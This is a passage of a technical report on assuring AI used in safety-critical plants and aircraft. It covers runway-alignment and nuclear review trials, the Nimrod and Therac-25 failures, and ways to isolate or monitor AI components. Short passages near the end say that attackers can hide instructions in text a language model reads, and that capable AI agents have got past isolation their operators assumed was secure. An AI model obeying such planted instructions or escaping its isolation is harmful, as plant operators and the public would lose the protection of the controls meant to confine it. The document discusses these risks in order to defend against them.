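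Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt of this kind a defeater. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the people building a case record each defeater and then either refute it or accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can read the refutation. The method requires the smaller claims at each step to guarantee the claim above them. A reviewer should accept the conclusion only if they cannot think of any new information that would change it.

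The method separates measurements from the claims they must support in the safety case. For the transmitter, the Arrhenius formula connects the two by converting days in an oven into years of wear. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI evaluation lacks theories that lead "from something measured to something useful", for example from a score on test images to a claim about new runways.

Evidence can also be true but add almost nothing to the argument. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a network works at new airports. A network that works there would pass a test on familiar airports 99 per cent of the time, but one that doesn't might still pass 90 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise the reviewer's confidence only to 52 per cent. If the test used new airports instead, and a network that doesn't work there would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass would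 raise the reviewer's confidence to 91 per cent.

### GE's runway alignment study

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) wrote their safety arguments for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown, which might be needed if the pilots were incapacitated. The FAA sponsored the work, but it is not FAA policy. To make the test hard, the team assumed DAL A, two levels stricter than aviation's draft learning standard allows, after using DAL D in its previous trial.

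The team picked this system from four candidates by scoring them against weighted criteria. Publishability had the highest weight, and the maturity of existing verification evidence had a weight of zero. The study was therefore designed to develop arguments, not to prove that a product is safe.

#### Three cameras and one simulated runway

The design has a camera on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, which consists of an input filter and a neural network. The filter is meant to reject images unlike those in the training data. From each accepted image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The flight management system uses the three sets of estimates to determine a steering correction, which the autopilot carries out. Only one of the design's two versions includes a person who can override the autopilot.

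The images and the network came from earlier research and are publicly available. A flight simulator produced the images, one per second, from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B moving along a single runway in Washington state. Software cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, removed the colour and shrank each picture to 8 × 16 pixels. The network is small, with layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons before its two outputs.

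Its developers trained four versions, each on images from one lighting condition, and a fifth on all 179,327 training images. The table gives each version's average squared error on test images, where lower is better.

| Trained on | Afternoon test | Morning test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
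| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The version trained on everything did better at night than the one trained only on night images, and Paul and colleagues chose it for their study. They reasonably take the results as a sign that it generalises across lighting conditions, although its night error is still four to six times its error in the other conditions. The test does not show how the network would do on another runway, in another aircraft or through a real camera. It also provides no evidence about the nose and left-wing cameras, which see the runway from different positions.

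The error figures are hard to relate to safety because they combine position and heading in one number. If that number is the sum of squared metres and squared degrees, a night figure of 15.7 could mean a typical error of 4 metres in position and none in heading, or 4 degrees in heading and none in position. An average also does not show how often the error is large enough to take the aircraft off the runway.

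#### From failure conditions to requirements

The team identified failure conditions at three levels and rated all of them catastrophic.

| Level | Failure condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | Aircraft cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect steering | Aircraft cannot land safely |
| Perception units | All three stop supplying estimates | Flight management system may not find the path |
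| Perception units | Their combined estimates are dangerously wrong | Flight management system may steer along the wrong path |
| Network | Noise or distortion that was missing from the training data | Wrong estimates |
| Network | Inputs change over time, for example after a sensor update | Filter rejects the image and the network gives no estimate |

A neural network will sometimes be wrong even on an ordinary image that the filter correctly accepted. Paul and colleagues therefore count any network behaviour that can lead to a failure higher up in the system as a failure condition, even if that behaviour is acceptable for that kind of network. This is one of the study's most useful ideas because it stops an applicant from dismissing a dangerous output as normal statistical error.

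Four requirements follow. The perception unit must compute the angle between the aircraft and the centre line during approach and landing. The network must compute this angle when it receives a filtered image. The training data must include every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

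The failure conditions and requirements are illustrations, and the team did not assess the quality of the training-data requirement. A reviewer would still find large gaps, because the aircraft steers by both the angle and the distance from the centre line, but the requirements do not specify how accurate the angle must be or that the network must output the distance.

The rule about disagreement has more serious problems. It does not apply if two units agree on a wrong answer. The length of a cycle is also unspecified. At one image per second, the rate in the training data, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second would travel 600 metres before the announcement, compared with 20 metres at 30 images per second. If there is nobody to take over, an announcement only replaces incorrect steering with a loss of steering, which the team also rated catastrophic.

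#### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as another way to approve software, such as AI, that existing standards do not fit. A product must have three properties. Intent means its written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want from it. Correctness means it meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means any part not called for by the requirements has no unacceptable effect. In the turbine shutdown program, a wrong oil-pressure limit would violate Intent, and the leftover workshop switch would violate Innocuity.

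For each property, Paul and colleagues wrote a claim and a set of premises that an applicant would have to support with evidence. Several premises depend on assumptions or on work that someone else must do.

| Property | What the applicant must show | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable. The training data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. | Customers, engineers and regulators can specify and agree on those conditions. |
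| Correctness | Training was sound. The trained network and the installed version both meet the requirements on data kept apart from development. | The separate data represent real service. Others have verified the image processing, and it is identical in development, testing and flight. |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment has found every failure condition, and a requirement on the component or on the equipment after it deals with each one. | The list is complete. Others will verify that the flight management system meets its requirement. |

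Innocuity is the weakest of the three. Nobody can identify the parts of a neural network that no requirement called for, so the team searched for failure conditions instead. If the list of failure conditions is complete and each one has a remedy, no part of the component can cause unacceptable harm. The logic is valid, but the team concedes that it is hard to prove such a list complete for systems of this kind. One missed condition would defeat the argument, however good the evidence for the rest.

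The safety argument also depends on the filter, which has to recognise images outside the network's training. The study leaves open how to define such images when inputs are complicated. It also leaves open how to test whether data represent the operating conditions, how to detect a network's failures in flight, and how to assign those failures a probability, as engineers do for ordinary sensors. Without that probability, nobody can compare this design with aviation's one-in-a-billion target.

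The team included no evidence in the arguments and says that challenging questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate them. The study shows that engineers can state what a DAL A case for a neural network would have to prove, but not that anyone could prove it.

### The NRC's mock application

The nuclear trial had a less dangerous subject than the other trial, and it had a real reviewer. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a project in which Argonne National Laboratory supplied the application and Sandia National Laboratories the method for evaluating it. NRC staff took part in the project, which was meant to give the regulator and industry a documented way to evaluate such software.

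#### Diagnosing a sodium system

Some advanced reactors use liquid sodium as coolant. Oxygen that gets into the sodium forms solid oxide, which can block narrow passages. To prevent this, operators pass some of the sodium through a cold trap, a cooled vessel where the impurities crystallise out. Argonne's application proposed using PRO-AID, the laboratory's fault-diagnosis tool, to monitor a purification system of this kind at its sodium test facility.

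Engineers calibrate the tool's physics-based model of the system with plant data. When sensor readings differ from the model's predictions by more than the known uncertainties, the tool treats the difference as a symptom. It then combines the symptoms with the prior probability of each fault and ranks the possible faults by likelihood. The fault might be in a component, such as the cold trap, or in a sensor.

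For example, suppose a symptom has only two possible causes, a blocked trap or a faulty temperature sensor. A blockage would produce the symptom 90 per cent of the time, and a faulty sensor 30 per cent of the time. If engineers consider sensor faults four times as common as blockages, the probability of a blockage is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

The tool would rank the sensor fault first. If engineers instead assume that the two faults are equally common, the result is 0.75, and the tool would rank the blockage first. For a new type of reactor, engineers have few records to help them choose between those starting figures.

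#### The readiness grid and the reviewers' questions

The evaluation had two steps. The reviewers first checked whether the safety analysis was complete enough to review, using a grid Steinmetz and colleagues had developed for judging how much to trust an AI system.

| | Level 1: not addressed | Level 2: basic | Level 3: systematic | Level 4: comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Tested on a broad benchmark | Tested on the specific task | Tested with end users, with strong estimates of uncertainty |
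| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Some consideration | Significant consideration, explained to users | Continuous testing |
| Transparency | Black box | Users have a coarse idea of how it works | Users have a useful idea | Users have an accurate idea |
| Safety and security | Unknown | Known weaknesses, basic safeguards | Measured weaknesses, broad safeguards | High confidence in its integrity |
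| Usability | None | Basic | Intuitive and well targeted | Adapts to the user and task |

The grid is a checklist for completeness, so an applicant could reach Level 3 for performance by testing the software thoroughly on the right task, even if it does badly.

In the second step, the reviewers examined how the same five areas affect safety. Vilim and colleagues group the requests for more information under three themes. Some were about method: how Argonne had divided its data, how the tool performed on the test portion, and how Argonne had verified the physics-based parts. Others were about behaviour, such as how accuracy varies with each input and what happens if a faulty sensor is removed.

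The longest list was about putting the tool into service. Reviewers wanted to know what performance would be good enough for deployment, how to set the prior probabilities and the threshold for detecting a fault, and how to tell whether the uncertainty estimates were right. They also asked when the model would need recalibrating, how the tool decides that a sensor is faulty, and how its advice would fit into existing maintenance procedures. A developer could test the model thoroughly and still be unable to answer most of these questions. The project team concluded that developers should consider deployment during research and safety reviewers should pay close attention to it.

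#### Deriving the accuracy from the system

One lesson from the project was that the accuracy required of an AI component should be derived from its effect on the safety of the whole system, but the project left that derivation to future work. Until someone does it, no one can answer the reviewers' question about acceptable performance.

Suppose a trap becomes blocked once in ten years, and the plant can tolerate one unnoticed blockage in 1,000 years. The tool may then miss at most one blockage in 100. If staff also take sodium samples that reveal nine out of ten of the blockages the tool misses, the tool may miss one in ten. By the formula for failure-free tests, the tool would have to detect 29 blockages in a row to show this with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 299 without sampling. In either case the blockages would have to come from a test facility, since even 29 would take 290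 years at one plant.

The looser figure assumes that no common cause would make both the tool and the samples miss a blockage. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which need their own limit because staff may stop responding if there are too many.

The trial shows that outside reviewers can ask probing, specific questions about an AI application without a new rulebook. It is much weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because PRO-AID relies on a model of pipes, pumps and heat that an engineer can inspect. The reviewers could therefore ask how Argonne had verified the physics, a question that would not have applied to the runway network.

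An NRC workshop agenda called the work a preliminary safety analysis, and the laboratories expected to publish a full report in early 2026. NRC staff also planned a research letter that would use the exercise to develop evaluation options for a variety of uses. According to Iyengar, the agency's researchers were still developing a possible framework in May 2026 for evaluating machine learning used to monitor passive components. The framework covers autonomy, reliability and explainability.

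Other regulators and companies have practiced a similar review. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants in a project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency prepared a mock case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. The case covered security, safeguards and environmental protection as well as safety.

### Four questions for both trials

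Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their 2024 paper mainly about AI companies' safety frameworks, but the four questions they ask apply to any critical system.

**What is the system?** Safety depends on where and how people use a product, which is why the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI developers often draw the system's boundary too narrowly, around the algorithm. The GE team considered the whole aircraft when it assessed hazards, but its arguments cover only the network and its filter. The sodium reviewers drew a wider boundary by asking about maintenance procedures and whether users might trust the tool too much.

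Neither trial produced a figure for how good the AI has to be. The GE team assumed the strictest grade but did not derive an accuracy requirement from it, and the nuclear team recognised that it needed to derive one but had not done so. Bloomfield and Rushby regard hazard analysis and checking safety requirements as among the hardest and most failure-prone steps in engineering a critical system. They found that a prominent proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI covered only three of the eight steps they list and omitted both of these.

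Critical systems need different development methods, so a team cannot reach a target of 10⁻⁹ by doing ordinary development more carefully. For DAL A, the GE team added two more cameras and perception units and a check in the flight management system, but it had no stricter way to develop the network itself. The nuclear project did not examine how the review would change for a more critical use.

A safety case has to support a judgement of how safe the system is and of how confident the assessor can be in that assessment. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident should expect to be wrong one time in 20. The confidence required depends on the consequences of a mistaken approval. If staff at the plant stop trusting its fault-diagnosis tool, they can switch it off and return to manual checks, provided the plant has kept the people and procedures to do so. A mistaken approval of the runway system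 might be discovered only through an accident.

Bloomfield and Rushby also consider it stronger to argue that something cannot happen than that it is unlikely. For example, a power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, and this is more convincing than any calculated probability. Neither trial made such an argument for its AI.

They fear that AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use inadequate methods for the right ones, or fail to explain its conclusions to the people affected. They particularly criticise developers who rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and then fix the problems found by adjusting the same model. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse. The runway study has a milder version of the problem, because one of its remedies for a network that fails on distorted images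 is to train it on more of them. That may well help, but the safety case still needs independent evidence that it has.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have revealed the danger.

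Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems, the contractor, had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified when it presented the work as finished. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the documents "risk cases" to change what their authors look for.

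In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the broader criticism that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. She argued that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe, and said there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods.

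Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance, which their defeaters are meant to counter. They also suggest writing counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. A related approach is to start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it.

A counter-case for GE's runway system might be that the estimates from all three cameras are wrong on the same dark night. The network's error is highest at night, and darkness affects every camera. Suppose each network is dangerously wrong on one night landing in 10,000, and one in 20 of those failures affects all three in the same way. The estimates would agree, so the flight management system would give no warning. The probability of such a failure would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ per night landing, or 5,000 times the aviation target if each flight lasts an hour.

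The designers could reply that the system would land the aircraft only if the pilots were incapacitated. If that happened on one flight in a million, the probability would fall to 5 × 10⁻¹² per flight, well within the target. But this reply does not work for an aircraft that always lands itself, one of the two versions in the study. The safety argument therefore still needs a claim about how often the system will be used, and measurements of how often the networks fail together.

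Counter-arguments of this kind can become paperwork too, if the people writing them choose only doubts that they can easily answer. Independent review can guard against this only if the reviewers have the time and expertise to find their own objections and the authority to withhold approval. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had not done the job properly. In the NRC exercise, Sandia's reviewers found questions that Argonne's application had left open, although both laboratories were partners in the project and no licence depended on the answers.

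## Separating AI software from the safety system and limiting what it can do

If nobody can show that an AI system is reliable enough, the applicant can try to design the plant so that safety doesn't depend on it. Conventional equipment then keeps the AI's output within safe limits or acts when the AI fails, and the applicant has to prove that this equipment works. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) suggest this approach. They reason that if every output the conventional equipment allows is safe, people can trust the overall design instead of the AI.

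The fewer ways the AI has of acting on the plant, the less anyone has to prove about it.

### No connection and one-way links

The surest way to stop an AI system from moving a valve is to keep it disconnected from the plant's controls. A document assistant, for example, can run on an office network with no wired or wireless link to those controls. It can then affect the plant only through people who act on its answers, which requires different safeguards.

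Condition monitoring needs live data, so complete isolation would make it useless. A one-way link lets readings out and nothing in. The usual device is a data diode, which has a light source at the plant end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other end, so no signal can travel back, whatever the software on either side does. Because the receiving computer cannot report a lost message, the sender often transmits everything more than once. A firewall can also block incoming traffic, but it is software, and a wrong setting or an intruder can let that traffic through again. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for the agency's reviewers, mentions a hardware one-way device as an acceptable way to keep intruders from reaching safety systems electronically.

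*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* recommends the same pattern for operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners in Australia and five other countries. The guidance advises owners to push data out to the AI instead of giving the AI standing access to the plant's network. Large language models usually already run on business networks, using exported data, while smaller predictive models may run close to the equipment.

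Some control equipment now comes with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, so an owner could acquire a two-way link without deciding to install one. CISA therefore tells buyers to ask suppliers where the AI runs, whether it can work without the internet and how to switch it off.

### Hard limits on commands

AI that controls equipment must be able to send it commands. In the PUR1 experiment, for example, a learned component moved a control rod to hold a small reactor's power steady. A conventional device between such a controller and the rod's motor can block any command to withdraw the rod too fast or too far.

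Physical limits provide even stronger protection. Research reactors often have a regulating rod for fine adjustments, and designers can give it so little effect on the chain reaction that pulling it all the way out would not cause a sudden surge in power. The safety argument then doesn't depend on the error rate of the AI controlling the rod, because its mistakes cannot cause that accident.

US rules already require a reactor's protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of rod control, such as an accidental rod withdrawal (Criterion 25, Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50). A plant that replaced a conventional rod controller with a learned one could reuse the existing analysis, as long as the new controller could cause nothing worse than the malfunctions it covers. But an AI system that also managed the feedwater pumps might mishandle the rods and pumps at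 the same time, which an analysis of a single rod malfunction would not include.

Limits on individual commands can also fail to prevent a harmful sequence of commands. If the AI may change the power by 1 percentage point a minute between 90 and 100 per cent, it could go from 90 to 100 and back three times an hour. That would wear out the rod drive and strain the fuel without breaking a limit. A cap on the number of movements per day would prevent this, but only if the designers anticipate the problem.

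### A runtime monitor with a fallback controller

Fixed limits have to be safe in the worst conditions, so they are usually tighter than necessary. A runtime monitor instead checks conditions continuously. In the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, thoroughly checked controller takes over when the monitor detects danger.

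The difficulty is choosing the moment to take over. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes a safe region, which excludes outcomes such as collisions, from a smaller recovery region, where the simple controller can still keep the system safe. A car approaching a wall shows the difference. If it travels at speed v and brakes at a rate a, it needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. A car 30 metres from the wall has not hit anything yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. If the monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 4 metres, so the monitor must act while the wall is still at least 44 metres away.

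A monitor of this kind has saved a pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g while flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not need information about why the pilot had stopped flying, and a monitor can likewise supervise a neural network without anyone understanding how the network reaches its decisions.

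ASTM F3269, an ASTM International standard, sets out this architecture for aircraft. Developers assure the monitor, switch and recovery functions as strictly as the hazard demands, but can provide less evidence for the complex function that these parts supervise. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also treats runtime limits as a practical complement to testing and proof, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible.

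Developers can change the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, which Hobbs and colleagues list as an advantage. But the accident rate also depends on how often the system needs that mechanism. If a new model makes ten times as many dangerous mistakes, the mechanism has to intervene ten times as often. Hobbs and colleagues accept that, even with a safety mechanism, developers still need some confidence in the main controller.

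The fallback also has to leave the system in a safe state. A car can stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't, so its fallback might be to circle, which works only until the fuel runs low. A reactor can shut down but still needs cooling.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design that relaxes the requirement for a fully verified fallback. The design checks each proposed command while the system runs, and accepts it only if a safe plan would still exist afterwards. Otherwise the system follows the last plan that passed. In the paper's case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Engineers using this design must instead show that the checking program and its model of how the aircraft flies are correct.

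#### What a monitor may safely use

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested a monitor in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, while a simple program looked for obstacles with lidar, which measures distances by laser. The program is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. From this, engineers can calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. To simulate the network missing an obstacle, the team recorded its commands on a clear road and replayed them with an obstacle in the way.

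The car hit an obstacle in its lane on every run without the monitor and always stopped with it. But the monitor also stopped the car when the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger.

To reduce needless braking, Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the network's lane estimate. Safety standards forbid a monitor to rely on unverified AI output, and the team's own analysis shows why. In the original design, a fault that misleads the network's obstacle detector cannot get past a working monitor. But if the detector and the monitor both rely on the same learned stage, a single fault in that stage can make both miss an obstacle. The team permits the lane estimate because the obstacle detector does not depend on it.

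Even so, their change gives up some protection. If the lane estimate is wrong, the monitor might ignore an obstacle straight ahead that would have made the original version brake. The team's guarantee excludes that case and also assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles are standing still or moving away. These are large assumptions for a road, though similar ones might be easier to meet in a plant.

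### Hardwired trips and the nuclear separation rules

A hardwired trip uses relays or analogue circuits, rather than a program, to compare a sensor signal with a limit. A mechanical interlock physically prevents a dangerous state. For example, a lift's doors stay locked until the car arrives. The AI has no input to either, so a wrong command cannot change the limit or open the lock.

In US nuclear plants, Criterion 24 requires the protection system to be separate from the control systems. If a control component or a component shared by both systems fails, the remaining protection must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. The rule allows some sharing but limits connections between the systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

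An AI controller might read the reactor's power from one of the four trip channels. If that channel's sensor drifts low, the controller withdraws the rods to raise the power, and the same channel fails to detect that the power is too high. Engineers must also assume one unrelated failure among the other three channels, which leaves two, enough to trip the reactor. In a plant with three channels, the same two faults would leave only one, so the controller would need its own sensor.

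Criterion 22 calls for diverse equipment or methods in the protection system, as far as practical, so that a single cause does not disable every channel. Criterion 23 requires the system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it is disconnected or loses power.

Digital equipment makes separation harder to see, because two functions may share a network, a power supply or a display. NRC reviewers assess connected systems by the standards for the most important one. If a trip signal can reach the breakers only through control equipment, everything on that path belongs in the highest safety category. An AI controller on that path would need evidence as strong as that required for the trip function. Giving the trip signal a direct route to the breakers avoids this requirement.

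Operators also need a way to act when the automatic system fails, as they did at Salem in 1983. NRC policy requires independent displays and manual controls. These need not be hardwired, but the controls must start whole safety functions, such as shutting down the reactor or isolating the containment. An applicant may also propose another approach that is equally safe. The Westinghouse AP1000 reactor has a small set of dedicated switches for manual control, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). The displays matter as much as the switches because an operator who sees the plant only through an AI summary may not know when to act.

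Many plants with a digital protection system also have a second automatic one, called a diverse actuation system. The IAEA reports general agreement that such a system is an effective backup for specific events, but countries differ on how to classify it and on whether it may be digital.

The rules are looser for research reactors. NRC guidance accepts that most of them can operate without separating protection from control because they pose so little risk to the public. A company that wanted to repeat the PUR1 experiment at a power reactor would have to show the stricter separation required by Criterion 24.

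### The accident rate with an independent trip

Suppose an AI controller issues a dangerous command once per 1,000 hours, and an independent trip has a PFD of 10⁻⁴. An accident requires both failures, so its rate is

10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

or about one accident in 1,140 years of operation. Showing this rate for the AI alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30 million failure-free hours. With the trip in place, the evidence is within reach. An owner could record the AI's commands for a year without acting on them and expect to count eight or nine dangerous ones. The trip can go through the 46,050 simulated demands that a PFD of 10⁻⁴ requires.

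This controller would still be poor. It would trigger the trip almost nine times a year, and the PFD is not the usual measure at that frequency.

The multiplication also fails if the trip cannot respond to some of the dangerous commands. If s is the share of commands it cannot respond to, the accident rate becomes

10⁻³ × [s + (1 − s) × 10⁻⁴]

| Situation | Accidents per hour | About one accident in |
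|---|---|---|
| The trip is fully independent | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| One dangerous command in 100 results from a faulty sensor that also blinds the trip | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| One dangerous command in 20 keeps every reading within the trip's limits | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 years |
| Staff bypass the trip for 1 per cent of operating time | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |

With the shared sensor, cutting the trip's PFD to 10⁻⁵ lowers the accident rate by less than 1 per cent, because nearly all the accidents come from cases the trip cannot detect. The owner would do better to buy a separate sensor.

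Plausible errors are harder to deal with. A trip that watches only the reactor's total power would not react if the AI arranged the rods so that one corner of the core overheated while the total stayed normal. Laboratory tests would not reveal this gap, because they measure how the trip responds to the conditions it was built to detect. Engineers have to work through what the AI could do wrong and check that a sensor would detect each error.

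Tightening the trip's limits catches more errors but causes more false trips. If a monitor gives a false alarm every 100 hours and a real one every 1,000, ten alarms in eleven are false. Staff may then be tempted to raise the limit or bypass the monitor. False trips can also cause accidents. If they shut a reactor down ten times a year, and the cooling fails after one shutdown in 10,000, they add about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, which is slightly more than the rate for the AI with a fully independent trip.

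### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat a patient with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays that it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A rotating table moved the target into place. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, it would hit the patient directly.

Independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this on an earlier model, the Therac-20. For the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result.

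In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but the strong beam fired without the target in place. In the 1987 accident in Yakima, Washington, the software used a counter to decide whether to check the table's position, and skipped the check when the counter was at zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and an operator happened to press the button at that moment.

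Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, found that the Therac-20's software contained the same fault that caused the Tyler accidents. On the older machine the fault had only blown fuses, because hardware interlocks stopped the beam. The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence that its interlocks worked, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence that its software was safe. AECL's safety analysis had left out software faults, yet it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After the accidents, AECL added hardware protection.

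A learned controller behind a good trip could build up the same kind of record. Ten years without an accident would be weak evidence that the controller is safe if the trip had stepped in several times a year. Anyone who wants to use such a record to argue for removing the trip first needs to count how often the trip acted.

### Attackers and assumed isolation

The accident rate above assumes that the controller and the trip fail independently, but an attacker can target both. In 2017 intruders reached the separate safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through its network and installed malicious software, later named Triton. The controllers had a key switch to block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attack was discovered when some of the controllers shut the plant down.

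AI gives attackers more ways to compromise a system. They can tamper with a model's data, or hide instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a maintenance record. A model that can only read exported data might then give bad advice, but one with access to the control network might carry out the instructions itself. Even without an attacker, language models can invent plausible but false information, so CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

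They also advise owners to:

- limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI
- add the AI's failures to existing safety and incident procedures
- log its actions under an identity of its own

The guidance is voluntary and leaves the numbers to the owner, who still has to work out how reliable the fallback must be.

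The UK's National Risk Register for 2026 warns that AI can also automate cyber-attacks on nuclear sites, making them faster and easier to launch, according to *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026). Rob Demain, the chief executive of a cybersecurity firm, said in July that newer and more powerful AI tools had put critical infrastructure at greater risk. Weaknesses that few attackers once had the skill to exploit may become easier targets, which is a reason to install one-way links and strict access controls promptly.

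EDF, which operates the UK's nuclear power stations, replied that the register's scenario is a disruption, not a safety accident, while investigators confirm that safety systems are unaffected. Good separation should produce that outcome, but the scenario assumes that the separation works, so it isn't evidence that it does.

The US government has tried to give defenders the same tools. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to help local utilities and other operators get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. It also sets up a voluntary clearinghouse to find software weaknesses and coordinate repairs.

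Capable AI agents have also got past isolation that their operators assumed was secure, so owners must test the separation rather than rely on a network diagram. A test team could try to send data backwards through a one-way link, give skilled attackers access to the AI's computer and see what else they can reach, or replace the AI's output with the worst command it can issue and check that the trip still works. The team should repeat these tests after any change to the network, since one new maintenance connection can undo the separation.

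### When the AI's output is the safety function

Limits that stop an AI system from taking dangerous actions cannot ensure that it takes necessary ones. If a neural network is used to recognise coolant leaks and trip the reactor, the main danger is that it misses a leak and sends no trip command. A monitor that only blocks unsafe commands cannot correct this failure.

If conventional pressure limits would trip the reactor in time without the network, designers can wire the network so that it can request a trip but never prevent one. Its mistakes can then cause only false trips. But if the network is meant to find leaks too small for the conventional sensors, no other equipment will respond when it misses one. If such a leak occurs once in 100 years and the plant can tolerate one missed leak in 100,000 years, the network needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻³. Demonstrating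 this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 simulated leaks without a miss, and the result depends on how accurately the simulation represents real leaks.

GE's runway system has a similar problem. If the pilots are incapacitated and the camera system gives the autopilot wrong guidance just after touchdown, another system has little time to take over. Many large airports have a radio beam that marks the centre line, and a simple receiver could use it to check the network's output. But that receiver could also guide the aircraft by itself, so the network would add most at airports without the beam, where nothing can check it. The simulated car is a better candidate for confinement because detecting an obstacle and braking is much simpler than driving.

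CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC acknowledge that conventional technology cannot always prevent the consequences of an AI failure. They may still accept the AI if those consequences are mild. They give the example of a robot that handles hazardous material inside a sealed glove box, where the small risk of damaging the box may be worth the reduction in workers' radiation dose. When the consequences are severe, the regulators expect developers to first demonstrate methods for verifying the AI itself.

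## Judging AI software that only advises people

When AI software only gives advice, suppliers and owners usually argue that a person checks each answer before acting on it. That check is a safeguard, so an assessor needs to know how often it fails. Experiments suggest that people often miss wrong advice, especially when the software is usually right.

### From a wrong answer to a hazard

| Wrong answer | What the person does | Possible result | Last chance to notice |
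|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of a backup pump's history omits an overdue seal replacement | An engineer leaves the job out of the next maintenance period | The pump fails in an accident | The next pump test |
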